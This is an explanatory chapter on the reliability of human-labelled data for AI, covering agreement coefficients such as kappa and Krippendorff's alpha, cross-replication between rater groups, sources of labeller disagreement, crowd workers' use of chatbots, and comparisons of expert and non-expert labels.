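The best-known scale for interpreting kappa comes from a 1977 article by Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called values up to 0.20 "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

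Krippendorff's cut-offs come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as newspaper articles. He considered data reliable if alpha was at least 0.80, and fit only for tentative conclusions if it was between 0.667 and 0.80. Klie and colleagues report that he later called 0.80 the absolute minimum and preferred 0.90.

None of these cut-offs follows from a theory of how much error a project can tolerate, and the scales contradict each other. A score of 0.78 is "substantial" to Landis and Koch, "excellent" on a 1999 scale that Klie and colleagues list, and good enough only for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. Still, Klie and colleagues note that Artstein and Poesio found Krippendorff's limits to work well in practice, and that datasets with lower scores tended to be unreliable.

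Applying the same cut-off to another task is harder to justify. A and B would go from "substantial" to "slight" agreement just because harmful answers became rarer. The choice of coefficient can also change which category a result falls into. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same cases. On the Landis and Koch scale, that kappa is "moderate" and that AC1 is "substantial". Vach and Gerke object to applying the scale to AC1, because Landis and Koch made it for kappa and AC1 is usually higher.

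Some tasks rarely reach the usual cut-offs. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, cite typical scores of 0.2 to 0.4 for judging whether online comments are toxic, and 0.3 to 0.5 for judging which of two products or results users prefer. They argue that a fixed cut-off of 0.6 is unreasonable for such work and has led many teams to stop reporting agreement. Agreement was never reported for ImageNet (images) or SQuAD (questions about text), two of the most cited datasets in AI.

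### Would a different group agree?

Wong and colleagues propose having a second group label the same items and comparing the two groups' scores, instead of holding a score to a fixed threshold. They tested the idea on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. The raters chose from 30 emotions, plus "unsure". The videos, platform and form were the same in all three cities, so any differences had to come from the raters.

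Ordinary kappa, extended to more than two people, measures agreement within each city. To measure agreement between cities, Wong and colleagues introduced cross-kappa, which has the same form as the coefficients in the previous section, 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, but every pair of labels has one label from each city. *D*ₒ is how often the two labels differ for the same video, and *D*ₑ is how often they differ when the videos are paired at random.

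Cross-kappa will be low if raters can't even agree within their own city, so a low value need not mean that the cities differ. To allow for this, Wong and colleagues divide it by the geometric mean of the two cities' own scores:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(*K*₁ × *K*₂)

*K*₁ and *K*₂ are the kappas within each city. If the second group reproduces the first group's work perfectly, including its noise, the result is 1.

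| Emotion | Cities compared | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Contemplation | Budapest, Kuala Lumpur | 0.12, 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

A low kappa can make labels look like poor work even when another crowd might not do much better. For awe, raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur had equally low scores and a fairly similar pattern of answers. Contentment is more worrying, because raters agreed within each city but there was no detectable agreement between the two. For contemplation, a team that had worked only in Kuala Lumpur would have been pleased with its score of 0.75, with no way of knowing that people elsewhere would apply the label to different videos.

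Most teams can't afford to label everything twice. Wong and colleagues suggest that people the team trusts, such as experts or the researchers themselves, relabel a random subset, with at least two labels per item. If the crowd workers agree with each other much more than the trusted labellers do, the workers may be colluding, or the guidelines may have oversimplified the task. If they agree much less, the guidelines may be too vague, the workers may be unevenly qualified, or the crowd may just be more varied than the trusted group.

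The method can't detect a mistake that both groups make. It is also unstable when agreement is low. For awe, an error of 0.03 in cross-kappa would move the normalised value from 0.69 to about 0.43 or 0.94. Wong and colleagues left the method's confidence intervals for future work.

### How precise is the score?

A confidence interval shows how much a score might have differed if the team had happened to pick other items. One way to calculate it is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample from the labelled items, allowing repeats, and recalculates the coefficient. After thousands of rounds, the range that covers the middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval.

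For A and B's common batch, the standard formula gives an interval of about 0.68 to 0.92. With only 100 items, the team can't tell whether its labels would pass Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80. The interval for the rare batch is roughly −0.2 to 0.4, because kappa there depends almost entirely on a handful of answers. If A and B had both said "harmful" for two of the ten answers they disagreed on, kappa would have been 0.39 instead of 0.11. In the clinical trials that Zec and colleagues studied, the interval around the kappa of 0.04 ran from −1 to 1, which covers every possible value of kappa.

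As a rule of thumb, Klie and colleagues recommend about 500 items to estimate a score of 0.80 to within 0.05. In their review, 91 agreement scores were computed on only part of a dataset, and about half of those used 200 items or fewer. They found no confidence intervals for agreement scores.

The usual confidence intervals for an agreement score account for the uncertainty from sampling items, but not from sampling raters. In *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, Gwet (2008) pointed out this omission in earlier formulas. With thousands of videos, a team in Kuala Lumpur could have put a very narrow interval around its score of 0.75 for contemplation, and readers could not have told from it that the score in Budapest was 0.12.

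Something similar can happen when people check labels for errors. TACRED's creators inspected 300 items from the dataset, which labels relationships mentioned in text, and estimated that about 6.7% of the labels were wrong. Other researchers later inspected every item and found that 23.9% were wrong. The later checkers probably had a different idea of what counted as an error. Klie and colleagues treat the gap as a lesson about small samples, but if the 300 items were a random sample, the confidence interval for the first estimate would be only about 4% to 10%, so sample size can't explain most of the gap.

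### Which labellers disagree, and do they agree with themselves?

An overall score can hide one unusual labeller. Suppose four of five labellers have a kappa of 0.80 with one another, and the fifth answers at random. Six of the ten pairs score 0.80 and four score about zero, so the average is about 0.48. The team might rewrite its guidelines when it only needed to look at one person's work. A table of scores for each pair would show that the low scores all involve the fifth labeller.

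An agreement score doesn't show who is right. The one labeller who knows that bleach and vinegar give off chlorine gas would stand out for disagreeing with everybody else. Somebody has to read a sample of the disputed items before removing any labellers.

A team can also give labellers some of the same items again a few weeks later. If all mistakes were independent slips, labellers with 80% accuracy would match their own earlier answers on 68% of items, as often as they match a colleague's. If they match their own answers on 95% but a colleague's on only 68%, most of the disagreement is stable, and telling them to be more careful won't fix it. They read the guidelines differently, hold different views or have different gaps in their knowledge.

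This check is easy but rarely done. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology that found 56 reporting it. One researcher they interviewed didn't know anybody had ever done it, while another called it "low-hanging fruit". There is no agreed waiting time between the two rounds. People may remember their answers if the wait is too short, and their understanding of the task may have changed if it is too long.

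### What teams do with their scores

In 298 of the publications that Klie and colleagues reviewed, people had labelled or written the data. Of these, 52% reported some measure of agreement, and about half of those gave the number without comment. Comparisons with earlier studies were rare, at 5%. Some publications described their scores in their own words, and a few called scores below 0.3 "reasonable". Most of the alphas were below 0.667. Klie and colleagues drew their sample from leading conferences and suspect typical practice is worse.

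Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study of managers who treated low agreement as a sign of bad work and refused to pay large numbers of labellers. When agreement is low across a whole project, unclear instructions or items that nobody could label are more likely causes than bad work.

Trying to raise agreement scores can also discard useful information. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had worked on a project that labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as remarks that sexualised a woman. Witnesses and lawyers kept interrupting each other, and the team couldn't agree on whether to label each sentence or each exchange. It chose exchanges, partly because that would raise agreement. Under that rule, five repetitions of an insinuation within one exchange counted as one, even though a jury may be more affected by hearing it five times than once.

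## Why do labellers disagree?

Two people may label the same photograph differently because it is blurred, because one of them is tired or knows less about the subject, or because they understand the question differently. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, a sharper photograph won't help if the question has two reasonable readings. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) sorts these causes using a model from survey research, a field that also deals with people giving different answers to the same question.

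### Four sources of disagreement

In the model, the chance that labeller *i* gets item *j* right on occasion *t* depends on a score:

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = *μ*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ

*μ*ⱼ is the item's true label, *β*ⱼ is the item's difficulty, *ρ*ᵢ is the labeller's lasting tendencies, and *σ*ᵢⱼₜ is momentary lapses. A label is more likely to be correct when the score is higher.

This version assumes that each item has one true label. For tasks where that is doubtful, Chew and colleagues replace *μ*ⱼ with *μ*ⱼ + *δ*ᵢⱼ. The extra term is the gap between the usual reading of an item and the reading that labeller *i* would stand by after thinking it over. They illustrate the four sources with two people who each label a statement twice:

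| Source | Statement | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty (*β*) | "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression." | The claim is false, but both people call it unverifiable both times. |
| Lasting differences (*ρ*) | Vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. | The person with medical knowledge is right both times, and the other is wrong both times. |
| Momentary lapses (*σ*) | Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is. | One person gets it right the first time and wrong the second. |
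| Personal interpretation (*δ*) | "You're being ridiculous." | One person finds it offensive both times, and the other never does. |

The coffee example involves no disagreement. The vitamin and "ridiculous" examples would look alike in a dataset because in both, two people give different answers and stick to them. But one labeller is wrong about vitamin D, while neither is necessarily wrong about the insult. A developer can't distinguish these cases using the labels alone and has to find out why people chose them.

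### How fine should the categories be?

Lapses show up most clearly when one person labels the same items twice. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026) sorted webcam images of Mount Fuji into four classes by how visible the mountain was: perfect, clear, cloudy or obscured. One of them labelled a reference set in May 2025, relabelled 232 of the images in August, and changed the label on 54% of them.

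Most changes in the visibility labels were small. Of the 161 images that got one of the four classes both times, 94% moved by at most one class, and 89% either stayed good (perfect or clear) or stayed poor (cloudy or obscured).

The 54% may also overstate how inconsistently this person labelled. The reference set had no class for unusable images, such as those taken in the dark, but the later labelling tool did. If the person labelled all of the other 71 images "unusable" in August, those images account for more than half of the changes, and only about a third of the 161 changed class.

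Other people had trouble with the same boundaries. Votes from twenty-two labellers, nearly all students, matched the reference label 49% of the time, came within one step of it 95% of the time, and agreed with it on good versus poor 90% of the time. When the reference label was "cloudy", 59% of their votes were for "obscured" and only 21% for "cloudy". The written rules distinguished "substantial cloud overlap" from a mountain "mostly or completely hidden", and people applied that distinction differently. Every labeller with more than thirty votes on reference images had this problem, so a few careless students can't explain it. More training is also unlikely to bring the students much closer to exact labels that the reference labeller couldn't repeat.

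Bible and colleagues conclude that categories should be only as fine as measured agreement supports. The coefficient S, which adjusts for the number of categories, rises from 0.32 with four classes to 0.80 with two, so the higher agreement isn't just an effect of having fewer categories.

With coarser labels, a photographer hoping for a perfect view learns only that the view is good. Since a team can merge fine labels later but can't split coarse ones, it makes sense to collect fine labels first if they take no longer, and decide what to merge after measuring agreement. Bible and colleagues suggest going further and asking labellers to estimate visibility from 0 to 100, which a team could convert into classes afterwards.

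### Vague rules, short deadlines and pay per task

Some disagreement comes from the way a developer sets up the work. In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) followed two professional teams as they looked for 22 persuasion techniques in internet memes. Each week an expert checked about 100 memes after the labellers had met and agreed on a joint answer for each. The expert found 1,102 techniques the teams had missed, 706 they had marked that weren't there, and 193 passages labelled with the wrong technique.

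Wrongly marked techniques came in bursts. In some weeks a team overused a few labels, such as "repetition" or "loaded language", and these errors dropped quickly after the expert went over the definitions. Labellers kept missing many techniques for much of the project. Bassi and colleagues infer that the first kind of error came from misunderstood definitions, and that the second came partly from overload and wandering attention, because it is hard to keep 22 techniques in mind while reading a joke. They had no comparison team working without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, the contrast suggests that explaining the definitions again does little to help labellers who already know them but have too many techniques to look for.

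Revising the guidelines can also create disagreement, because labels from before and after a revision follow different rules. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, note that teams may need several rounds of revision before their guidelines are clear. Suppose a team decides halfway through a project that insults between friends no longer count as harassment. A labeller who follows the guidelines perfectly will now contradict their own earlier labels. Unless the team relabels the old items or records which version applied to each, it can't tell whether a contradiction comes from the rule change or from a mistake.

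Labellers also need time to look things up. The 27,500-character guidelines for the long-text task described earlier take about 20 minutes to read once, so a person with a few minutes per item will work largely from memory. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises a Bloomberg investigation of contractors who rated answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. The contractors described reviewing answers at "breakneck speeds", some for as little as $14 an hour. These accounts are evidence of pressure, but they don't measure how many ratings it changed.

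Pay per task creates similar pressure without a deadline. At 10 cents an item, a labeller who takes a minute over each one earns $6 an hour, and one who takes 20 seconds earns $18. Stopping to check a doubtful case therefore lowers a labeller's hourly pay. Labellers also have a reason to skim the guidelines if they earn little or nothing for reading them. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary, warned in British job advertisements that lower rates might apply during initial training for a project. One US worker said the real rate was under $5 an hour once unpaid work was included.

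Payment rules can hide disagreement as well as cause it. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on labelling, describes workers who suppress their own judgement because clients refuse to pay for answers that differ from the expected one. These workers try to guess what the client wants, and their labels may agree closely for that reason alone.

### Random answers and chatbot answers

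A few labellers don't try to answer correctly. A contractor who had rated answers for several AI companies told the technology site 404 Media that they had either chosen at random or deliberately picked the worst answer, to sabotage the models (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*).

The two habits affect agreement differently. In the earlier example, labellers are right 80% of the time and agree with each other on 68% of items. They'll agree with a random clicker on 50%. If a saboteur judges as well as they do but always reverses the choice, they'll agree on only 32%. Agreement that far below chance is easy to notice, but a random clicker is harder to spot, especially on matters of taste, where honest people may agree on little more than half of the pairs.

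Other labellers use a chatbot to do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries came from a language model. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's style and checked its results against the workers' keystrokes. It classified all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything as human-written. But there were only 46 summaries, and with margins of error the estimates range from 20% to 61%.

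*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger study on another platform, Prolific, put the share at about 30%. Asking workers directly not to use language models, and showing them the text as an image they couldn't copy, cut the estimate from 28% to 16%. Both studies involved writing, so the figures don't carry over to simple labels, where workers have less to gain from using a chatbot to choose between "cat" and "dog".

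Rating a chatbot's answers falls somewhere between the two. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes how contractors for OpenAI read a real ChatGPT conversation, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and critique several possible replies. Eight days later, Cox reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI despite a ban. One contractor said that people used it "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors interviewed, said it removes anyone it catches.

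A handful of interviews can't establish how common this is, and the companies have trouble finding out too. According to an internal document, the people who check contractors' work were supposed to judge the overall pattern rather than rely on AI detectors. Other warning signs included repetitive wording and very fast work. Checkers can examine the text of a written critique, but if a contractor gives only a rating, they can only look at how long it took.

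Labels from a chatbot may well be more accurate than the ones they replace. On Prolific, the summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the key terms in the original abstracts, compared with 31% for the human ones. The AI summaries were also much more similar to each other. If two of three labellers paste an item into the same chatbot and get the same reply, that reply wins the majority vote regardless of the third label. The developer mistakes this for agreement between two people, and data meant to show which answers people prefer shows the chatbot's output instead.

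### When both labels are right

Labellers sometimes disagree because one of them is careless, confused or poorly informed. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in the 2010s that disagreement can also be a sign that an item is vague or ambiguous, and that models can benefit from this information. In 2022 Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for disagreement that comes from defensible differences in interpretation.

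One argument for taking disagreement seriously is that it persists even when many people label the same item. If people disagreed only through occasional slips, one answer should dominate once enough of them had labelled an item. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) cites ChaosNLI, which collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items that had already caused disagreement, and found that the disagreement persisted for most of them.

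Disagreement also depends on who the labellers are. Munir and colleagues describe a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which people from those communities marked more posts as aggressive than student labellers did. They attribute this to a protective attitude, which would make the disagreement one of interpretation. But the residents may also have recognised threats that the students missed, in which case the students were wrong. If the students lacked local knowledge, a developer should use the residents' labels. If both groups understood the posts but differed over what counts as aggression, the developer has to decide whose standard to use.

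Röttger and colleagues argue that a team should decide, before it writes the guidelines, whether to invite labellers' personal views, which they call the descriptive approach, or to impose one standard, which they call the prescriptive approach. The descriptive approach suits a researcher who wants to know how different people see hate speech, while the prescriptive approach suits a social media company that needs a filter to enforce its own policy.

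They tested the difference by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people, who marked each post as hateful or not:

| What the group received | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about set criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

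The short definition didn't work as a common standard. People who had it agreed with each other no more than people asked for a personal view, and the posts that divided one group didn't differ systematically from those that divided the other. Apparently the people with the definition still used their own opinions. A team that writes two sentences of instructions may therefore be collecting personal opinions while assuming it has set a standard.

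The detailed guidelines produced agreement, but someone who thinks they define hate speech badly would reject many of the labels everyone agreed on. Detailed rules also leave gaps. A whistleblower revealed in 2021 that Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of rules, and moderators still have to use judgement when the rules don't cover a post.

Inviting personal views has practical problems too. To represent a population's opinion of each item, a team needs dozens or hundreds of people per item. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that had 641 people per post, but for only 15 posts. Low agreement also stops being a warning sign, because the team asked for differences and can't tell a careless label from a sincere minority opinion.

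### Separating variation from error

The main objection to treating disagreement as information is that some of it comes from carelessness. A team that treats every label as a valid point of view will keep the mistakes too. Weber-Genzel and colleagues built the VariErr dataset to distinguish mistakes from real differences of opinion.

In the language inference task, labellers read a statement and decided whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Three master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers labelled 500 such pairs. They could give a pair more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who gave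 it still accepted their own explanation for it.

In one pair, the first statement is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two people answered "neutral" because the text gives no maximum price, and they stood by this later. Another answered "follows", with an explanation that nobody, not even its writer, accepted in the second round. The fourth answered "contradicts", arguing that the text gives 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That person later rejected this reasoning, although two of the others found it sensible. Only "neutral" was kept, but "contradicts" would have been kept too if the test had been whether most colleagues accepted an explanation.

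Across the 500 pairs, the four people had given 878 different labels, counting each label once per pair. By this test, 129 of them were errors. Removing these errors and the other explanations that their own writers rejected raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Some rise was to be expected, since people had read one another's reasons before deciding what to keep. After the clean-up, pairs still had 1.5 labels on average, so plenty of disagreement remained that people were prepared to defend. The pairs all came from ChaosNLI, which had selected them because earlier labellers disagreed, so an ordinary dataset would probably have fewer errors and less disagreement of this kind.

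The method relies on people recognising their own mistakes. Someone who misunderstands the guidelines in the same way both times will defend a wrong label, and it will pass as a legitimate interpretation. People can also give up a reasonable answer because a colleague argues confidently against it, and that answer will then be counted as a mistake. The method is also slow. The two rounds took each person about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per pair. A team could spend that long on a sample of disputed items, but hardly on a whole crowd-labelled dataset.

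### How much does each source contribute?

VariErr has both repeated judgements and explanations, so Chew and colleagues used it to test their model. They counted errors in two ways. The first compared each label with the consensus, meaning the label whose explanations had won the most approval. The second asked only whether the labeller later rejected their own explanation. The table shows how much the tendency to make errors varied, as standard deviations on the logarithmic scale of the odds:

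| Variation between | Errors against the consensus | Errors by the labeller's own later judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Labellers | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Trials | 0.22 | not measured |

Errors, measured against the consensus, depended more on the item than on the labeller. An average labeller was wrong about 18% of the time on an average item. The error rate rose to 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only to 23% for a labeller one standard deviation more error-prone. Sentence length and the number of shared words made almost no difference.

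The figure for trials is weak evidence about momentary lapses, because nobody labelled the pairs again from scratch. The two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same label, one of which also depends on whether the labeller still accepted the explanation.

Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error, which raises the error rate from about 6% to 35%. Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Chew and colleagues called an item ambiguous if labellers had accepted more than one answer as valid, but the consensus allowed only one, so anyone who chose another valid answer was automatically counted as wrong. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes where disagreement is concentrated and doesn't show that ambiguity causes errors.

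The pattern reverses when labellers judge their own answers. Errors then vary mostly between people and very little between items. By this measure, the odds of error are about a third lower for ambiguous items. People tended to stand by their answers to these items, even when others disagreed.

Four people are too few to show how much labellers vary in general, even with 500 items. One unusually self-critical person could account for much of the 1.19. Even if the model had measured each person's tendency exactly, the true standard deviation in the wider population could be anything from about 0.7 to more than 4. The 0.30 is just as uncertain, with a range of about 0.2 to more than 1, so labellers in general might vary more than items even when the consensus is the standard. These four people were also unlike typical crowd workers, who seldom have a background in linguistics.

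Chew and colleagues also propose testing whether a task has one truth or several by looking at who accepted whose explanations. If acceptance varies mostly by item, people are probably aiming at the same answer and finding some items hard. If it varies far more by labeller, and by particular pairs of labeller and judge, than by item, people probably have different but stable interpretations.

For VariErr, the standard deviation was 1.08 between judges, 0.97 between items, 0.48 between labeller–judge pairs and 0.13 between labellers. Chew and colleagues conclude that personal interpretation describes this task better than a single truth does, but the evidence is less clear than they suggest. Items vary more than labellers or pairs, which is the opposite of what their test predicts for personal interpretation. Judges vary most, but that may only mean that some approve explanations more readily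 than others. In four of the 16 pairs, people also judged their own work, which they may treat more kindly.

The variation between pairs is the best evidence for shared interpretations, but Chew and colleagues point out that two people can also accept each other's reasoning because they take the same shortcut or have the same training. To separate these explanations, they recommend having more people label the same items, repeating some items over time, and recording each labeller's expertise and working conditions.

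## How close do non-experts come to experts?

How close non-experts come to experts depends heavily on the task. Most fluent readers can tell whether a headline is sad about as well as a linguist can, but very few can check a chemist's reasoning.

### Five language tasks from 2008

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, put five language tasks on Mechanical Turk and collected ten labels for every item. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

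| Task | Ten workers combined | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how similar two words are, such as "boy" and "lad" | Correlation of 0.952 with published ratings | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% correct | Experts agreed with each other on 91% to 96% |
| Decide which of two events happened first | 94% correct | No expert figure for this version |
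| Choose which of three meanings "president" has | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best software |
| Rate headlines for six emotions, from 0 to 100 | Correlation of 0.67 with experts | 0.58 for a single expert |

On the "president" task, the workers' vote differed from the gold label only once, for a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. The gold label wrongly identified him as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers disagreed with it.

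Six experts had already rated the headlines, so Snow and colleagues could work out how many workers it takes to replace one expert. A single expert's ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with those of the other experts, and a single worker's had 0.42. Averaging four workers raised this to 0.59. The number needed to match one expert varied by emotion, from two workers for anger, disgust and sadness to nine for surprise, and even ten fell slightly short on fear. The comparison also favours the workers because it sets an average of several people against one expert's ratings, and an average of four experts would have beaten a single expert too.

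Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they thought non-experts would find natural and easy to learn. The texts were short, the instructions were brief and included examples, and every answer was either a multiple choice or a number in a fixed range. Workers needed to read English well but didn't need specialist knowledge. The researchers also simplified some of the work. The original event task had fourteen possible relations between events, and experts agreed 77% of the time. Workers only had to choose between "before" and "after", so their 94% doesn't mean they did better than the experts.

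### Restaurant reviews labelled by four groups

A more recent experiment shows what happens as a task gets harder. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers, students, an expert and a language model label the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews.

In the easier task, labellers chose which subjects a sentence commented on (food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general) and whether each comment was positive, negative or neutral. In the harder one, they also highlighted the words that named the thing being judged. For "The staff were friendly and obliging", the right answer is to highlight "staff" and choose "service" and "positive".

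Three crowd workers and three students, most with little or no labelling experience, labelled each sentence for each task, and a majority vote decided the final labels. The language model, Google's Gemma 3, was given 30 worked examples and labelled each sentence five times, again with a majority vote. The expert was a doctoral student who revised an existing set of labels. Donhauser and colleagues then trained several models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 other sentences. Two experienced labellers had labelled those sentences separately, then discussed their disagreements to settle the correct answers.

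The study measures both agreement and model performance with F1. For two labellers, F1 is twice the number of labels they share, divided by the total number they gave. If one person gives four labels, another gives six, and three match, F1 is 6/10, or 60%. The table shows the results, using the best trained model on the harder task.

| Source of labels | Agreement, easier task | Agreement, harder task | Trained model, easier task | Trained model, harder task |
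|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 79.0% | 32.4% | 85.6% | 65.5% |
| Students | 63.4% | 50.5% | 85.7% | 69.3% |
| Language model | 97.2% | 90.2% | 84.9% | 66.2% |
| Expert | one person only | one person only | 86.4% | 71.5% |

Agreement between the two people who made the answer key was 87.2% on the easier task and 72.2% on the harder one, higher than among the students or crowd workers. But these two labelled different sentences from the other groups, and they refined the guidelines together after each batch.

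The students' low agreement on the easier task came largely from two people who misread the guidelines. They labelled every sentence for all five subjects, using "neutral" for any subject the sentence didn't mention. A typical sentence needed only about 1.25 labels, so a student who gave five could not score above 2 × 1.25 / (1.25 + 5) = 40% against one who followed the guidelines. Agreement was 51% and 52% in two of the five batches and at least 81% in the others.

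Voting removed nearly all of these mistakes. The students' final labels included 61 neutral ones, and the expert's included 56. Voting would have kept the mistakes if two of the three students on a batch had misread the guidelines in the same way. Donhauser and colleagues added a warning to the crowd workers' form after seeing the problem, so the crowd's higher agreement on this task isn't evidence that crowd workers are more careful than students.

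Voting worked less well on the harder task. Crowd workers often highlighted too much text or split a phrase into single words. Voting kept a label only if a majority chose the same subject, sentiment and exact phrase, so it discarded many correct observations when people disagreed about where the phrase ended. The crowd's final set had 1,040 labels and the students' had 1,092, while the expert's had 1,426.

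For the easier task, it hardly mattered whose labels a model learned from. For the harder one, the best model scored 6 points higher when trained on the expert's labels than on the crowd's, and another model scored almost 13 points higher. Part of this gap may come from the expert's familiarity with the project's conventions. The expert had helped to curate the original dataset, and the people who wrote the answer key had to settle questions such as whether a job title counts as a phrase to highlight. A labeller who made different but equally sensible choices would lose points.

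### Specialist questions

The gap is much larger when a task requires knowledge that most people don't have. GPQA, released in 2023, is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. The question writer's answer is treated as correct. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields got 34% right, despite spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question with free use of the web. Guessing would have given 25%. Experts in the relevant field got 65%, or about 74% after allowing for mistakes they later recognised.

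GPQA's questions exaggerate the usual gap between experts and non-experts, because the writers tried to make them hard for non-experts. GPQA Diamond exaggerates it further, because it includes only the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a guide to AI benchmarks, gives the human scores on Diamond as 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts. The 65% can't be right for the original experts, who by definition answered every Diamond question correctly.

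Non-experts can also struggle to tell which material is worth using. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a test covering 285 graduate subjects, at first used crowd workers to find sources for its questions. Experts judged the resulting questions too easy or unreliable, and experts then took over the search.

### Rating stories

It is harder to tell how much expertise matters when people rate writing. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, asked workers and three English teachers to rate 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model. The passages were up to 150 words long. There was no answer key, but the researchers expected the human stories to score higher, since GPT-2 often wandered off the subject. These are the average ratings, out of 5, for how relevant a story was to its prompt:

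| Raters | Human stories | GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one kind of story | 3.46 to 3.71, depending on the day | 3.44 |
| Workers who saw both kinds side by side | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The workers in the second row could mostly recognise an irrelevant story once they had something to compare it with, although the first and last rows suggest that workers can't. The teachers had a similar advantage, because they rated all the human stories a week before the GPT-2 ones, whereas each batch of workers was new. Effort also differed. About 42% of the workers' ratings came from people who typically took less than 40 seconds per story, while teachers averaged 70 seconds on the human stories. The experiment therefore shows that the usual way of collecting crowd ratings was unreliable, but not how much of the problem was due to a lack of expertise. Hiring teachers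 cost slightly more, at $187.50 for 200 stories compared with $144 for workers.

Better AI writing has also made experts' and non-experts' preferences diverge. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed people pairs of literary excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by a chatbot, both imitating the same author. Readers with a master's degree in creative writing preferred the chatbot's prose about a quarter of the time, while other college-educated readers preferred it slightly more often than not. The trained readers agreed with each other moderately well (a kappa of 0.41), while the general readers hardly agreed at all (0.08).

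Many of the general readers preferred the chatbot's excerpts, which wasn't a mistake, because they were asked which excerpt was better written. A publisher of popular fiction might want their opinion, while a literary magazine might want the experts'. After the chatbot was trained further on an author's complete works, both groups preferred its excerpts.

### Why extra people can't replace missing knowledge

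Suppose non-experts rate something on a numerical scale, and each rating is off by a shared error *b* plus a personal error with variance *W*. If the personal errors are independent, the average of *m* ratings has an expected squared error of

*b*² + *W*/*m*

Hiring more people shrinks the second term but not the first. Lapses of attention mostly add to *W*, because people lose concentration on different items. A gap in knowledge adds to *b* if it leads everybody to the same wrong answer.

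If the non-experts' shared error *b* is 0.8 and the variance *W* of their remaining errors is 1.44, the squared error is 2.08 for one person, 1.00 for the average of four and 0.65 for the average of a hundred. Four of these non-experts are as good as an expert whose squared error is 1.00. But no number of them can match an expert whose squared error is 0.50, because averaging can't reduce theirs below *b*², which is 0.64. A finding like "four non-experts equal one expert" therefore can't be carried over to a task with a larger shared error.

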